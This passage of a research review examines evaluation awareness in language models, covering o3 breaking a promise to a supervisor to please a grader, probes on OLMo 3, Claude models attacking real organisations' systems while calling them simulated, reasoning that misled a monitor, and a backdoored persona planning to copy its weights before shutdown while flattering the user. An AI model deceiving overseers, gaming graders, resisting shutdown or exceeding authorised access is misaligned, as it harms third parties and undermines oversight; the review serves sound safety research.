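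In the most serious test, Højmark and colleagues put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not complete its coding assignment without it.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
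| Believes the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In one run, the late version wrote in its reasoning, "From the scenario description earlier: there is a doc snippet that says", and recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. The prompt contained no such snippet. The model was treating its training documents as part of the prompt. After reasoning that the grader would probably check only whether the code passed, it made the promise and broke it.

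A second honesty test, which tempted the model to falsify reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern, as did choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the training run, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents.

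Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, though, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Two models that a different group had trained to cheat on coding tests favoured the grader more than the original models did. For one of them, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

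The researchers installed the particular belief about what the grader wanted, but not o3's readiness to act on it, which grew during a real training run. This makes the study better evidence about ordinary training than the experiments with invented chatbots, though it covers only one run of one model. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The early version broke its promise less often than usual after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discussed honesty so much.

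### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Outsiders usually can't check what ordinary training does to a model, because developers don't release the data or intermediate versions. OLMo 3's developers, however, released versions from every stage of training and much of the data.

OLMo 3 first learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining). Its developers then trained it to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two answers (preference training), and finished with reinforcement learning. A base model, which has had only pretraining, has never practised being an assistant, so anything it knows about tests came from its pretraining text.

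In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for such knowledge with a linear probe. They used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, with a real user announced in one and an AI evaluator in the other. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to get a direction from "user" to "evaluator". They then compared where prompts from an honesty benchmark called MASK and real requests to ChatGPT fell along that direction.

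In every version of OLMo 3, including the base model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions scored about 0.5. The probe did better after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. From that stage on, the direction hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). The direction in the base models was noticeably different, with a similarity of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

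Spoken awareness came later. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 responses from each version to MASK prompts, on a scale from 0 (no sign that the model suspects a test) to 3 (it changes its answer because of the suspicion). The table gives the share that scored above 0.

| Responses with any sign of suspecting a test | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
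| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) searched the sample answers that OLMo 3 had learned to imitate, which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. Of the answers to 6,735 safety prompts, 21% contained remarks about being tested. OLMo 3 may have learned to make some of its own remarks by imitating these answers. This explanation is simpler than the natural interpretation that OLMo 3 learned to distinguish tests from real use in pretraining, and that later training mostly taught it to mention the difference.

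In the preference training data, only 8% of the preferred answers to the same prompts contained such remarks. That may be why Bharadwaj and Kirk found that spoken awareness fell sharply at that stage. Heidari and colleagues saw it fall slightly in one size of OLMo 3 and rise slightly in the other, perhaps because they used different prompts.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also measured about 1.2% at the end of pretraining, and this figure rose by roughly half during reinforcement learning. Copying is a less obvious explanation for the rise, because in reinforcement learning the model practises on its own answers. They could not trace the source of the increase because the developers had not released those answers.

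### What the probe detects and what the model mentions

If a model mentions tests because it has recognised one, it should mention them most on the prompts that the probe rates as most test-like. Heidari and colleagues checked this in six open models and found almost no connection. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, did not exceed 0.19 at any layer. In four of the six models, the best of ten random directions correlated more strongly with mentions of tests than the probe did.

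The correlation could not have been high, because the models so rarely mentioned tests. If a share *p* of responses contains a remark and the rest tie at zero, even a probe that ranked all of those responses highest would reach a correlation of only about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). That ceiling is 0.41 for the larger OLMo 3, where 6.1% of responses contain a remark, and 0.07 for Nemotron, which hinted at a test in 0.17% of its responses. All the prompts in this comparison also came from MASK. A model might recognise every one of them as a test but comment on it only occasionally, and the correlation would then be weak even though the model was aware each time.

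Other evidence suggests that a model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to what it has recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Unprompted remarks about tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The question may have suggested to the models that they were being tested, but that would apply to both. A developer who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

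The probe also has problems. Devbunova showed that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat requests mostly detects format. Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 pairs matched in style and differed only in whom the prompt named as the listener, so the direction is unlikely to reflect style. That controls for style in the pairs used to build the probe, but the prompts they tested it on still differed in topic, style and length. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role, such as a supermarket manager who must hide the real reason for a closure, and few ordinary ChatGPT requests begin that way, so the probe could have reached 0.7 by detecting role-play.

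The results for individual layers add to the doubt. In OLMo 3, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, where the probe rated real requests as more test-like than the tests. In Nemotron, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in all later layers. Early layers are closest to the raw text, so if a model understood it was in a test, the signal would more plausibly appear in later layers.

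Heidari and colleagues answer the style objection better in another experiment, in which they pushed the models' internal activity towards "evaluator" as the models wrote. Three of the four models then talked more about being tested. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points out of 3 in the smaller Qwen model, 0.7 in the smaller OLMo 3 and 0.2 in the larger OLMo 3. A direction that represented only role-play or formatting should not make a model bring up tests. But the push was strong and artificial, and the direction may have little influence on what a model writes in normal use.

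*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues more generally that if a network's internal activity has enough dimensions, a probe can extract almost any smoothly varying property of the input from it, even one the network gives little weight. A probe AUROC of 0.7 in a base model is therefore modest evidence that the model contains information distinguishing tests from real requests, and weak evidence that it has any belief about being tested.

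Donnelly and colleagues tried to give probes a definite target. They trained the open model Qwen 3.5 27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign, so its presence or absence showed whether the model had taken the prompt for a test. Ten linear probes and two other techniques for reading internal activity all failed to predict the sign reliably.

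The model added the sign mostly to exam-style questions. With no instructions about its identity or situation, it added the sign to 90.8% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 7.7% of answers to real requests, and to none on HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. This pattern suggests that it was responding to cues in the questions. When the instructions identified it as one of the fictional family and stated that it was in an evaluation, however, it added the sign to 94.3% of its HarmBench answers, so it had also connected the sign with being tested. It used the sign even without being told which model it was, so it didn't need to be told that the documents were about itself. That goes further than imitating Pangolin, although the later training had reinforced the sign directly.

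The gap between what a model represents and what it expresses may not be limited to tests. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar gap for authorship. Post-training left the models' representation of the text itself largely unchanged, but altered the activity at the point where they formed an answer. If the same is true of tests, a change in how often a model mentions tests is weak evidence that its knowledge of them has changed.

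### Installed knowledge and ordinary training

Researchers who deliberately teach a model new facts use text that concentrates on those facts. Donnelly and colleagues' documents, for example, all described one fictional company and its models. Ordinary training text also contains papers and posts about AI tests, but they make up a tiny part of a vast and varied collection. Berglund and colleagues thought that training on such a collection could make a fact harder for a model to retrieve, or could give the model a richer picture of the world that the fact fits into.

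Højmark and colleagues' experience suggests that retrieval is a real obstacle. In their early attempts, the models could state the new facts when asked but often failed to use them in coding tasks. The researchers had to drop two parts of the standard recipe, including mixing in ordinary text, because they made the models less likely to recall the new facts. Even then, the models rarely recalled the facts in some tasks. A model that has picked up a fact about testing from a single paper, without such help, may be able to state it when asked but never apply it during a test.

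Some evidence does come from models that nobody had taught about tests for an experiment. For example, o3 emarked on alignment tests increasingly often during a training run that contained none. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. The difference became clearer as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is better evidence than a probe's score alone, because the model was evidently using that representation. However, the finding concerns graders in training, and a model could learn a great deal about those without being able to recognise a safety test.

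A more direct experiment would remove text about AI testing from the pretraining data, as Cam proposes for safety reasons, and train a second model on the rest. If the filtered model did worse on the first question of a situational awareness test, ordinary text about tests would account for the difference, but if both models did equally well, the ability would have come from something else. Berglund and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale with a copy of LLaMA without the Pangolin documents, but pretraining a large model twice is far more expensive than fine-tuning a small one.

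Even a clear result would not settle whether it matters in practice where a model's understanding came from. The late version of o3 broke its promise because of what it believed about the grader, and it might well have done the same if it had picked up that belief from a file halfway through the task.

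## The view that the distinction matters little for safety

On the third view, evaluators have little reason to care where a model's awareness came from. Suppose two models take a long safety test. One recognises the test from the first prompt. The other suspects nothing until it opens a planted document halfway through, and then works out what the testers are looking for. From then on, both can fake good behaviour and may look safer than they are. Evaluators should therefore measure how aware a model becomes and how much that awareness changes its behaviour.

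The forum post *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* defends parts of this view. It argues that recent models are already so aware of their situation that measuring their awareness reveals little new, and that developers can't reduce it much outside tests because models work better with more context. But the post doesn't claim that the source of awareness is irrelevant, and it accepts that awareness can undermine a test. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected a model's choices but not by how much. That complaint fits the practical advice but takes no side on whether the source of awareness matters.

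### What awareness does to behaviour

Awareness does not have one predictable effect on behaviour, which is a good reason to measure behaviour directly. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and varied only the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, much as models refused more when Garg and colleagues added their notes. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. When the prompt called the situation hypothetical, one small Qwen model complied 30.1 percentage points more often.

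Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes in framing, which does link awareness to behaviour. The other measures were poor substitutes for each other.

The kind of test a model thinks it is in also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two suspicions in the reasoning of Qwen 3 32B: that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability. An evaluator who counted both suspicions as awareness would miss this difference, even if they knew where the suspicion came from.

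Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of awareness by interfering with it. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that had become more prominent during alignment training. Many of these features related to fake or suspicious content, and suppressing some of them made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, as one would expect if awareness had been improving its behaviour.

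Removing only the remarks may achieve much less. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add notes on data types to their code more often in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable remarks about tests remained, but the model still added the notes 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the results show that such a gap can survive without remarks, but not how common this is.

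### Suspicion in a robot benchmark

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven robot-arm tasks, each combining a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one task, the user asked the robot to clear away a knife, but the only free space was in a child's toy box. In four of the six settings, the model answered questions or wrote a plan in a single turn. In the other two, which Alt calls closed-loop, it issued one command at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. The share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in the simplest chat setting to 47% in the robot simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for almost all of the increase.

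Among episodes with a hazard and visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. These averages mostly reflect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for 255 of the 397 episodes with suspicion, compared with 85 for Kimi K3 and 56 for Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in 603 episodes, but Alt could see only summaries of its reasoning. The two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, so their near-zero counts are weak evidence that they didn't suspect a test.

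Suspicion was lower in the closed-loop settings, even though a model has more time there to notice that something is artificial. Shorter reasoning does not explain the drop for DeepSeek, whose reasoning was longer in the simulator than in any single-turn setting.

Alt's harmless versions of the tasks suggest where the suspicion came from. When the prompt asked about an imaginary robot, DeepSeek suspected a test in 61% of episodes with a hazard and 80% of those without one, so something about the question itself was evidently enough to raise suspicion. In the simulator, the rates were 29% with a hazard and 14% without, so the hazard may have raised suspicion there. The operator may also have raised it by arguing with the model when it declined a hazardous task, which never happened in the harmless versions.

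DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Much of its suspicion occurred in the chat settings, where it almost never acted unsafely anyway, so the gap alone does not show that suspicion made it safer. The last two columns of the table show what the rates would be if suspicion made no difference within any setting, based on Alt's counts.

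| Share of episodes with a hazardous action | Suspected a test | No sign of suspicion | Expected from settings alone: suspected | Expected from settings alone: no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 28% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 56% | 63% |

The mix of settings accounts for more than half of the gap in DeepSeek and Kimi and all of it in Qwen. DeepSeek's remaining gap is about eight or nine fewer unsafe episodes than expected out of 255. This difference would be borderline significant if the episodes were independent, but they are not, because the model repeated each task ten times in the same scene.

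Even the remaining difference may not be caused by suspicion. A model that notices the hazard has reason both to decline and to wonder whether someone planted it. In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when the hazard came first, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before it.

Suspicion could also favour the unsafe action. In one simulator episode, DeepSeek considered whether to mix two chemicals that would release chlorine gas. It recognised that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then reasoned, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and mixed them. Alt warns that if suspicion generally makes models safer, simulated tests will underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use, but observes that suspicion did not systematically affect outcomes.

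### Predicting when awareness will appear

The practical advice to measure behaviour still holds. But evaluators usually care about more than the test they have just run, and knowing whether a model gained its awareness during the test or already had it helps predict whether that awareness will appear elsewhere.

Suppose one model recognises 92% of tests from the first prompt, while another has a 5% chance at each step of noticing something that gives the test away. After 50 steps, the second model will also have recognised the test in 92% of runs (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An evaluator who measured only the awareness reached by then would rate the two models equal. In a five-step test, however, the second model would recognise the test in only 23% of runs, while the first would still do so in 92%, as long as the opening prompt contained the same cues.

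SayDo gives a real example of the same difficulty. An evaluator who had seen DeepSeek only in chat would have greatly overestimated how often it would suspect a test in the simulator. The hazard also seems to have affected suspicion differently in the two settings, although the tasks were the same.

The source also determines what evaluators can do about the awareness. If it depends on a cue in the test, they can change the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. If the awareness comes from knowledge that applies to many tests, removing one cue will reduce it less. Developers might instead remove material about tests from the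 training data. Deckenbach and colleagues found that training on such documents can make models behave more safely in tests even when the prompts have not changed.

A tester can remove the cue that lets a model recognise a test, or a developer can remove the knowledge that gives the cue meaning, and either might be enough. But changing one test leaves the model able to recognise the next, and filtering the training data could remove knowledge that is useful for legitimate work.

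A defender of the third view could reply that evaluators should measure behaviour in every setting they care about, so that they don't need to know where a model's awareness came from. That would work if those settings were available. OpenAI could compare tests with similar situations from real use, but before a model's release its developer has to extrapolate from tests. The awareness a model reached is also hard to measure because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't show whether it recognised this while answering.

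### Claude models on the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Testers had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were right that they were in a test, but they needed to recognise that some of the systems they had reached were not part of it, and the evidence for that appeared only during the episode.

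Two of the models discounted this evidence. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. An internal research model spent more effort on the question and ran tests, but concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. It took 31% of the evidence it considered as a sign of a real system, compared with 66% when fresh copies judged the same evidence separately.

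The other two models had different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It mostly assumed the systems it found were part of the exercise, and only briefly considered that they might not be.

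The comparison for Mythos 5 somewhat exaggerates how much it ignored. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The fresh copies also lacked the earlier context, including the testers' assurance that there was no internet access. A model that trusted this assurance had good reason at first to think the outputs were probably simulated.

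Mythos 5 should still have concluded eventually that it was on the real internet. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a replica. Seven independent observations would multiply the odds of reality by 2⁷, or 128, making reality the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Its observations were not independent, since a sufficiently complete replica would explain all of them, but it never tested that possibility systematically.

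Anthropic then reran the model from points in the incident with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued with actions outside the exercise hardly changed, at about 45%. It abandoned its original plan in every run only when the output stated unambiguously that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

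Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the company's system in about two-thirds of runs with or without further evidence that the company was real, as one would expect from a model that already accepted this. A notice that it had no permission cut this to 23% of runs, and those interactions were mostly limited to reading information. A firmer instruction from the operator stopped them entirely.

These results are good evidence for the practical part of the third view. An evaluator who knew only whether each model thought its target was real would have predicted its actions badly. Opus 4.7's actions depended more on its beliefs about permission. Unless the evidence was unmistakable, Mythos 5 acted much the same even when there was a large change in what it said about whether the target was real.

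But the incident shows why evaluators need to know how a belief developed. When Anthropic inserted questions at different points in the run, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible effects on real systems in as many as 88% of its answers shortly after committing to its plan. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later approached zero, then rose to about 40% after the transcript was condensed for the second time. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these changes must have come from the context. Evaluators who stopped the test after 100 actions would have had a very different impression of what the model understood.

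The model's own recent actions seem to have been part of the cause. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, and Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before a harmful action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

Teaching Mythos 5 what the real internet looks like would probably not have helped much, given how well fresh copies recognised it. Anthropic suspects that training may have contributed in another way. Many training environments are simulations, which could lead a model to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly judged that a website or application was fake and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. However, this became less common during training, and Anthropic did not find a definite cause.

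More varied alignment training seemed to help. Some of the added exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Isolating the exercise from the internet would also have prevented the incidents, but would not have corrected the model's reasoning.

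Simulated tests are poorly suited to checking whether such a correction has worked, because a model that always assumed it was in a simulation would be right in every test, even though it would be wrong on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

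It is also uncertain what Mythos 5 believed. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they thought these were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answer was private (27%, up from 13%). Tools that translate internal activity into text also produced text suggesting the internet was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated. Those tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

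The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

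## First trials, flipped labels and removed reasoning in language models

If a model understands its situation before a test, it should be able to answer correctly without examples or feedback. Its knowledge should also help on its first attempt at an unfamiliar problem, and its behaviour should not depend entirely on the reasoning it writes out. Researchers have tested language models on each of these points, but mostly with tasks that have little to do with situational awareness.

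### Telling dropout from noise

Even without a hint in the prompt, a model could in principle detect from a disturbance in its internal activity that it was being trained. Developers sometimes train networks with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers passing through the network to zero and scales up the rest. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one number, and developers switch it off after training. Gaussian noise instead adds a small random amount to every number, and researchers have sometimes used it on finished models.

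*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eight open models can tell the two apart. According to the models' technical reports, none was trained with either, although they had very likely learned about both from text.

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a model's activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it a question with two possible answers. They recorded the answer it rated most likely, without letting it write any reasoning first. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models picked out the disturbed sentence from a pair about 80% of the time or more, and most did so perfectly. They also answered correctly when asked which of the two sentences was about animals, so the disturbance was not simply biasing them toward the disturbed sentence.

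Naming the disturbance was much harder. Most models did somewhat better than chance without examples, but only Qwen 3 32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily more accurate on both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger. The table gives the results for Qwen 3 32B.

| Qwen 3 32B, no examples | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "dropout" when it was dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
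| Answered "noise" when it was noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average accuracy | 50.1% | 56.8% |

At the weakest setting, the model answered "dropout" almost every time. Its average at the strongest setting was still unimpressive, but the preference for "dropout" hides some of its ability. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating a subject's ability to detect something from its preference for one answer, implies that a model with the same sensitivity and no preference would be right about 74% of the time. The synonyms "masking" and "jitter" gave a more direct check, because Qwen 3 32B had almost no initial preference between them. With these words, it identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time.

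Dropout might also have made the model favour a word for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore tried 50 other pairs of words on the two Qwen models, including "X" and "Y" and "vanilla" and "chocolate". None produced the same steady rise for both disturbances. The models had apparently connected something in their own activity with what "dropout" and "noise" mean. The prompt described dropout as random neuron dropping, but nobody had shown the models what either disturbance was like. The researchers cannot yet explain how the models made the connection.

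Most of the other models had to learn the distinction during the episode. Most models improved when the prompt included one to nine pairs of labelled examples, and three averaged more than 75% correct, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near chance. A tester who always supplied nine pairs could not have told which models could do part of the task without them.

### Teaching models the wrong names

Examples may improve a model's performance by helping it apply what it already knows about dropout and noise, or by teaching it to distinguish two unfamiliar signals for which "dropout" and "noise" are arbitrary names. To find out which, Fornasiere and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". The swapped labels should be harder to learn only if the model already expects the right names, because it then has to overcome that expectation first.

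They compare this to the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "blue" is printed in green. Heyes's Direct and Reverse groups relied on the same principle. Singh and colleagues used a different control, shuffling labels to break their link with meaning. Flipped labels are still perfectly consistent, so a model can learn them.

Some invented figures show how an expectation would affect the scores. Suppose that without examples a model favours the right name by 3 to 2, so it is correct 60% of the time. One pair of examples multiplies the odds of whichever name it teaches by 3. With correct labels, the odds become 9 to 2, and the model gives the taught answer 82% of the time. With flipped labels, the odds of the taught answer start at 2 to 3 and rise to only 2 to 1, or 67%. A model with no expectation would score 75% either way. If a longer series of examples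 multiplied the odds by 20, the two scores would be 97% and 93%. A tester who gave many examples could therefore easily miss the expectation.

In the experiment, the models that beat chance without examples could learn the flipped labels, but less well or more slowly than the correct ones. So they could learn a new use of the words during the episode, but something they had learned before it interfered.

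A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show an expectation about meaning, because a word might suit one of the disturbances for some other reason. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore also taught the models to use names such as "X" and "Y", and then flipped those. For Qwen 3 32B, flipping "X" and "Y" made much less difference, and which version was easier depended on which disturbance was stronger. With "dropout" and "noise", or their synonyms, the correct version was easier for most strengths. Gemma 4 31B showed a similar but much weaker pattern, even though it had given no clear sign of the ability without examples. It may have had an expectation too weak to show up until it was given examples.

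The flipped labels are good evidence that Qwen 3 32B expected certain names before it saw any examples. They give much less evidence of why it expected them, which could be anything from a loose association to a real understanding of what dropout does. Fornasiere and colleagues also never asked the models whether they were in training, and a model could recognise dropout without concluding that it was being trained.

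### Using knowledge on the first attempt

A model can also have useful knowledge but not apply it until it has made some progress on the new problem. Two recent studies looked for this in reasoning puzzles. Neither tested situational awareness, so they are evidence only of how models use knowledge in general.

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players open a door by pushing two of seven levers in the right order. Three combinations work, and players have 30 attempts to find them all. In some rooms the three combinations share their first lever, and in others they share their last. In an earlier study, people needed an average of 8.97 attempts to find their first working combination, but 4.99 if they had already played in a room with the same pattern.

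Xiang and colleagues gave four models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2) a written list of the solutions to an earlier room. The levers in the new room were in different positions, but the pattern was the same. None of the models found its first solution significantly faster than without the list. Two of them found the second solution in fewer further attempts with the list: Gemini needed 1.13 instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek 5.57 instead of 7.52. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models had to find one solution in the new room before they could apply the pattern, though they allow that ordinary in-context learning may be part of the explanation.

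The comparison with people is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the people had played in the earlier room themselves, while the models only read about it. Gemini also had little room to improve, because without any help it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts, fewer than people with experience needed.

A player who knows the pattern still doesn't know which lever is which. If players could see only whether the door opened, one who tried pairs of levers at random would need 10.75 attempts on average to find a first solution. One who knew the pattern, and so tried a different lever in the shared position each time, would still need 9.25. Real players could also see whether a lever moved, so these figures are only a rough guide. But people improved much more than this, probably partly through practice at the game itself, as Harlow's monkeys did when they formed learning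 sets.

If models do the same in situational awareness tests, a model that knows a lot about safety tests might show no sign of it until something in the episode matches what it knows. Its first answers would then show less than it knows, as Heyes thought might happen in a chimpanzee's early trials.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which the rule changed without warning. On each trial, a person or model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and chose left or right. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct side switched for all four words at once. A subject that could not anticipate the switch would normally get the next trial wrong, so Zeng and Wang left that trial out. They scored the first appearance of a different word after the switch. A subject that had learned each word separately would get this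 wrong too, while one that knew all the answers reversed together could get it right after a single mistake.

Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the subject did significantly better than chance on these trials. Without special training, open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families met this standard in 16.2% of valid sessions. After fine-tuning on similar sequences, they met it in 76.1%, and their average accuracy on the scored trials rose from 45% to 77%.

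To pass a session with 12 switches, a subject needs 10 correct answers, so a model that got such trials right 80% of the time would pass only 56% of sessions. Zeng and Wang found that people passed more often than models, but they had excluded 17 of the 58 people for scoring below 80% over the whole session. Someone who relearned all four words after every switch would make about four mistakes in an average block and score about 83%, so a few slips would exclude them. The people who remained were therefore more likely to have noticed that the answers reversed together.

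The fine-tuning result does not depend on that comparison. Training had taught the models that the answers reverse together, but they still needed one outcome during the episode to find out that a switch had happened, so their next correct answer relied on both. Similarly, a model in a situational awareness test could know from training how testers build scenarios but need one suspicious file to realise that it was in one. A tester who scored only the answers after the file would have no good way to tell how much of the model's success came from training and how much from the file.

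### Changing or removing the reasoning

Testers can also change a model's written reasoning to find out how much its behaviour depends on what it works out during the episode. A 2026 forum study did this with two models that other researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. One, based on Nemotron 49B, had learned from invented documents to add notes on data types to its code during tests. The other, RogueQwen, is a version of Qwen 3 32B with a hidden persona that is desperate to keep existing. When it suspects a test, it conceals this with extreme flattery.

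The experimenters collected about 500 samples of reasoning from each model and deleted the sentences about whether the model was in a test or in real use. They then trained each model to prefer the edited reasoning to the original. They did not train on the final answers, and they left out samples that could have taught the models anything about the notes or the flattery.

The Nemotron model had mentioned tests in 22% of its responses in tests, and it almost completely stopped doing so. It also stopped behaving differently in tests, where it added notes to 3% of its answers, down from 14%. Its original rate outside tests was 6%. RogueQwen mentioned tests in 67% of its responses in tests, down from 99%, but it flattered the user as often as before, in 86% to 89% of them. In one case, it treated a coming shutdown as real in its reasoning and planned to copy its weights to safety, then told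 the user it was thrilled about the clean-up.

The experimenters attribute the difference to how the two models were made. RogueQwen's developers had included training examples with no reasoning, so it learned to flatter whenever certain cues appeared. Even before the new training, switching off its reasoning had not affected the flattery. When the experimenters switched off the Nemotron model's reasoning, it wrote notes no more often in tests than outside them.

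This explanation is plausible, but the study compared only two models, which also differed in size, in the behaviour they had learned and in the cues that triggered it. The experiment was meant to remove reasoning about tests, but RogueQwen's reasoning still mentioned them most of the time. The training also left more responses incomplete, raising the share from 3% to about 17% for the Nemotron model and from 0.2% to about 12% for RogueQwen.

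The Nemotron model learned from the documents that tests call for notes, and it used reasoning to apply that knowledge. The disappearance of its behaviour along with its remarks therefore doesn't show that it learned about tests during the episode. RogueQwen's behaviour did not need reasoning, but that doesn't show deeper understanding, because a habit of flattering in response to certain words is closer to a chimpanzee's rule about visible eyes. Removing the reasoning can show how a model gets from a cue to an action, but a tester needs other evidence to find out where the model's knowledge came from.

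Deleting remarks about tests also has a different effect from removing reasoning altogether. Another experiment used a simpler version of the Nemotron model, which added notes to about 70% of its answers when told it was in a test and 12% when told it was in real use. When instructed to answer without reasoning, the model added notes to about 25% and 11%, respectively. But when the experimenter kept regenerating its reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, about half of the answers still contained notes. The reasoning may have influenced the answers without mentioning tests, for example through a focus on professional coding standards.

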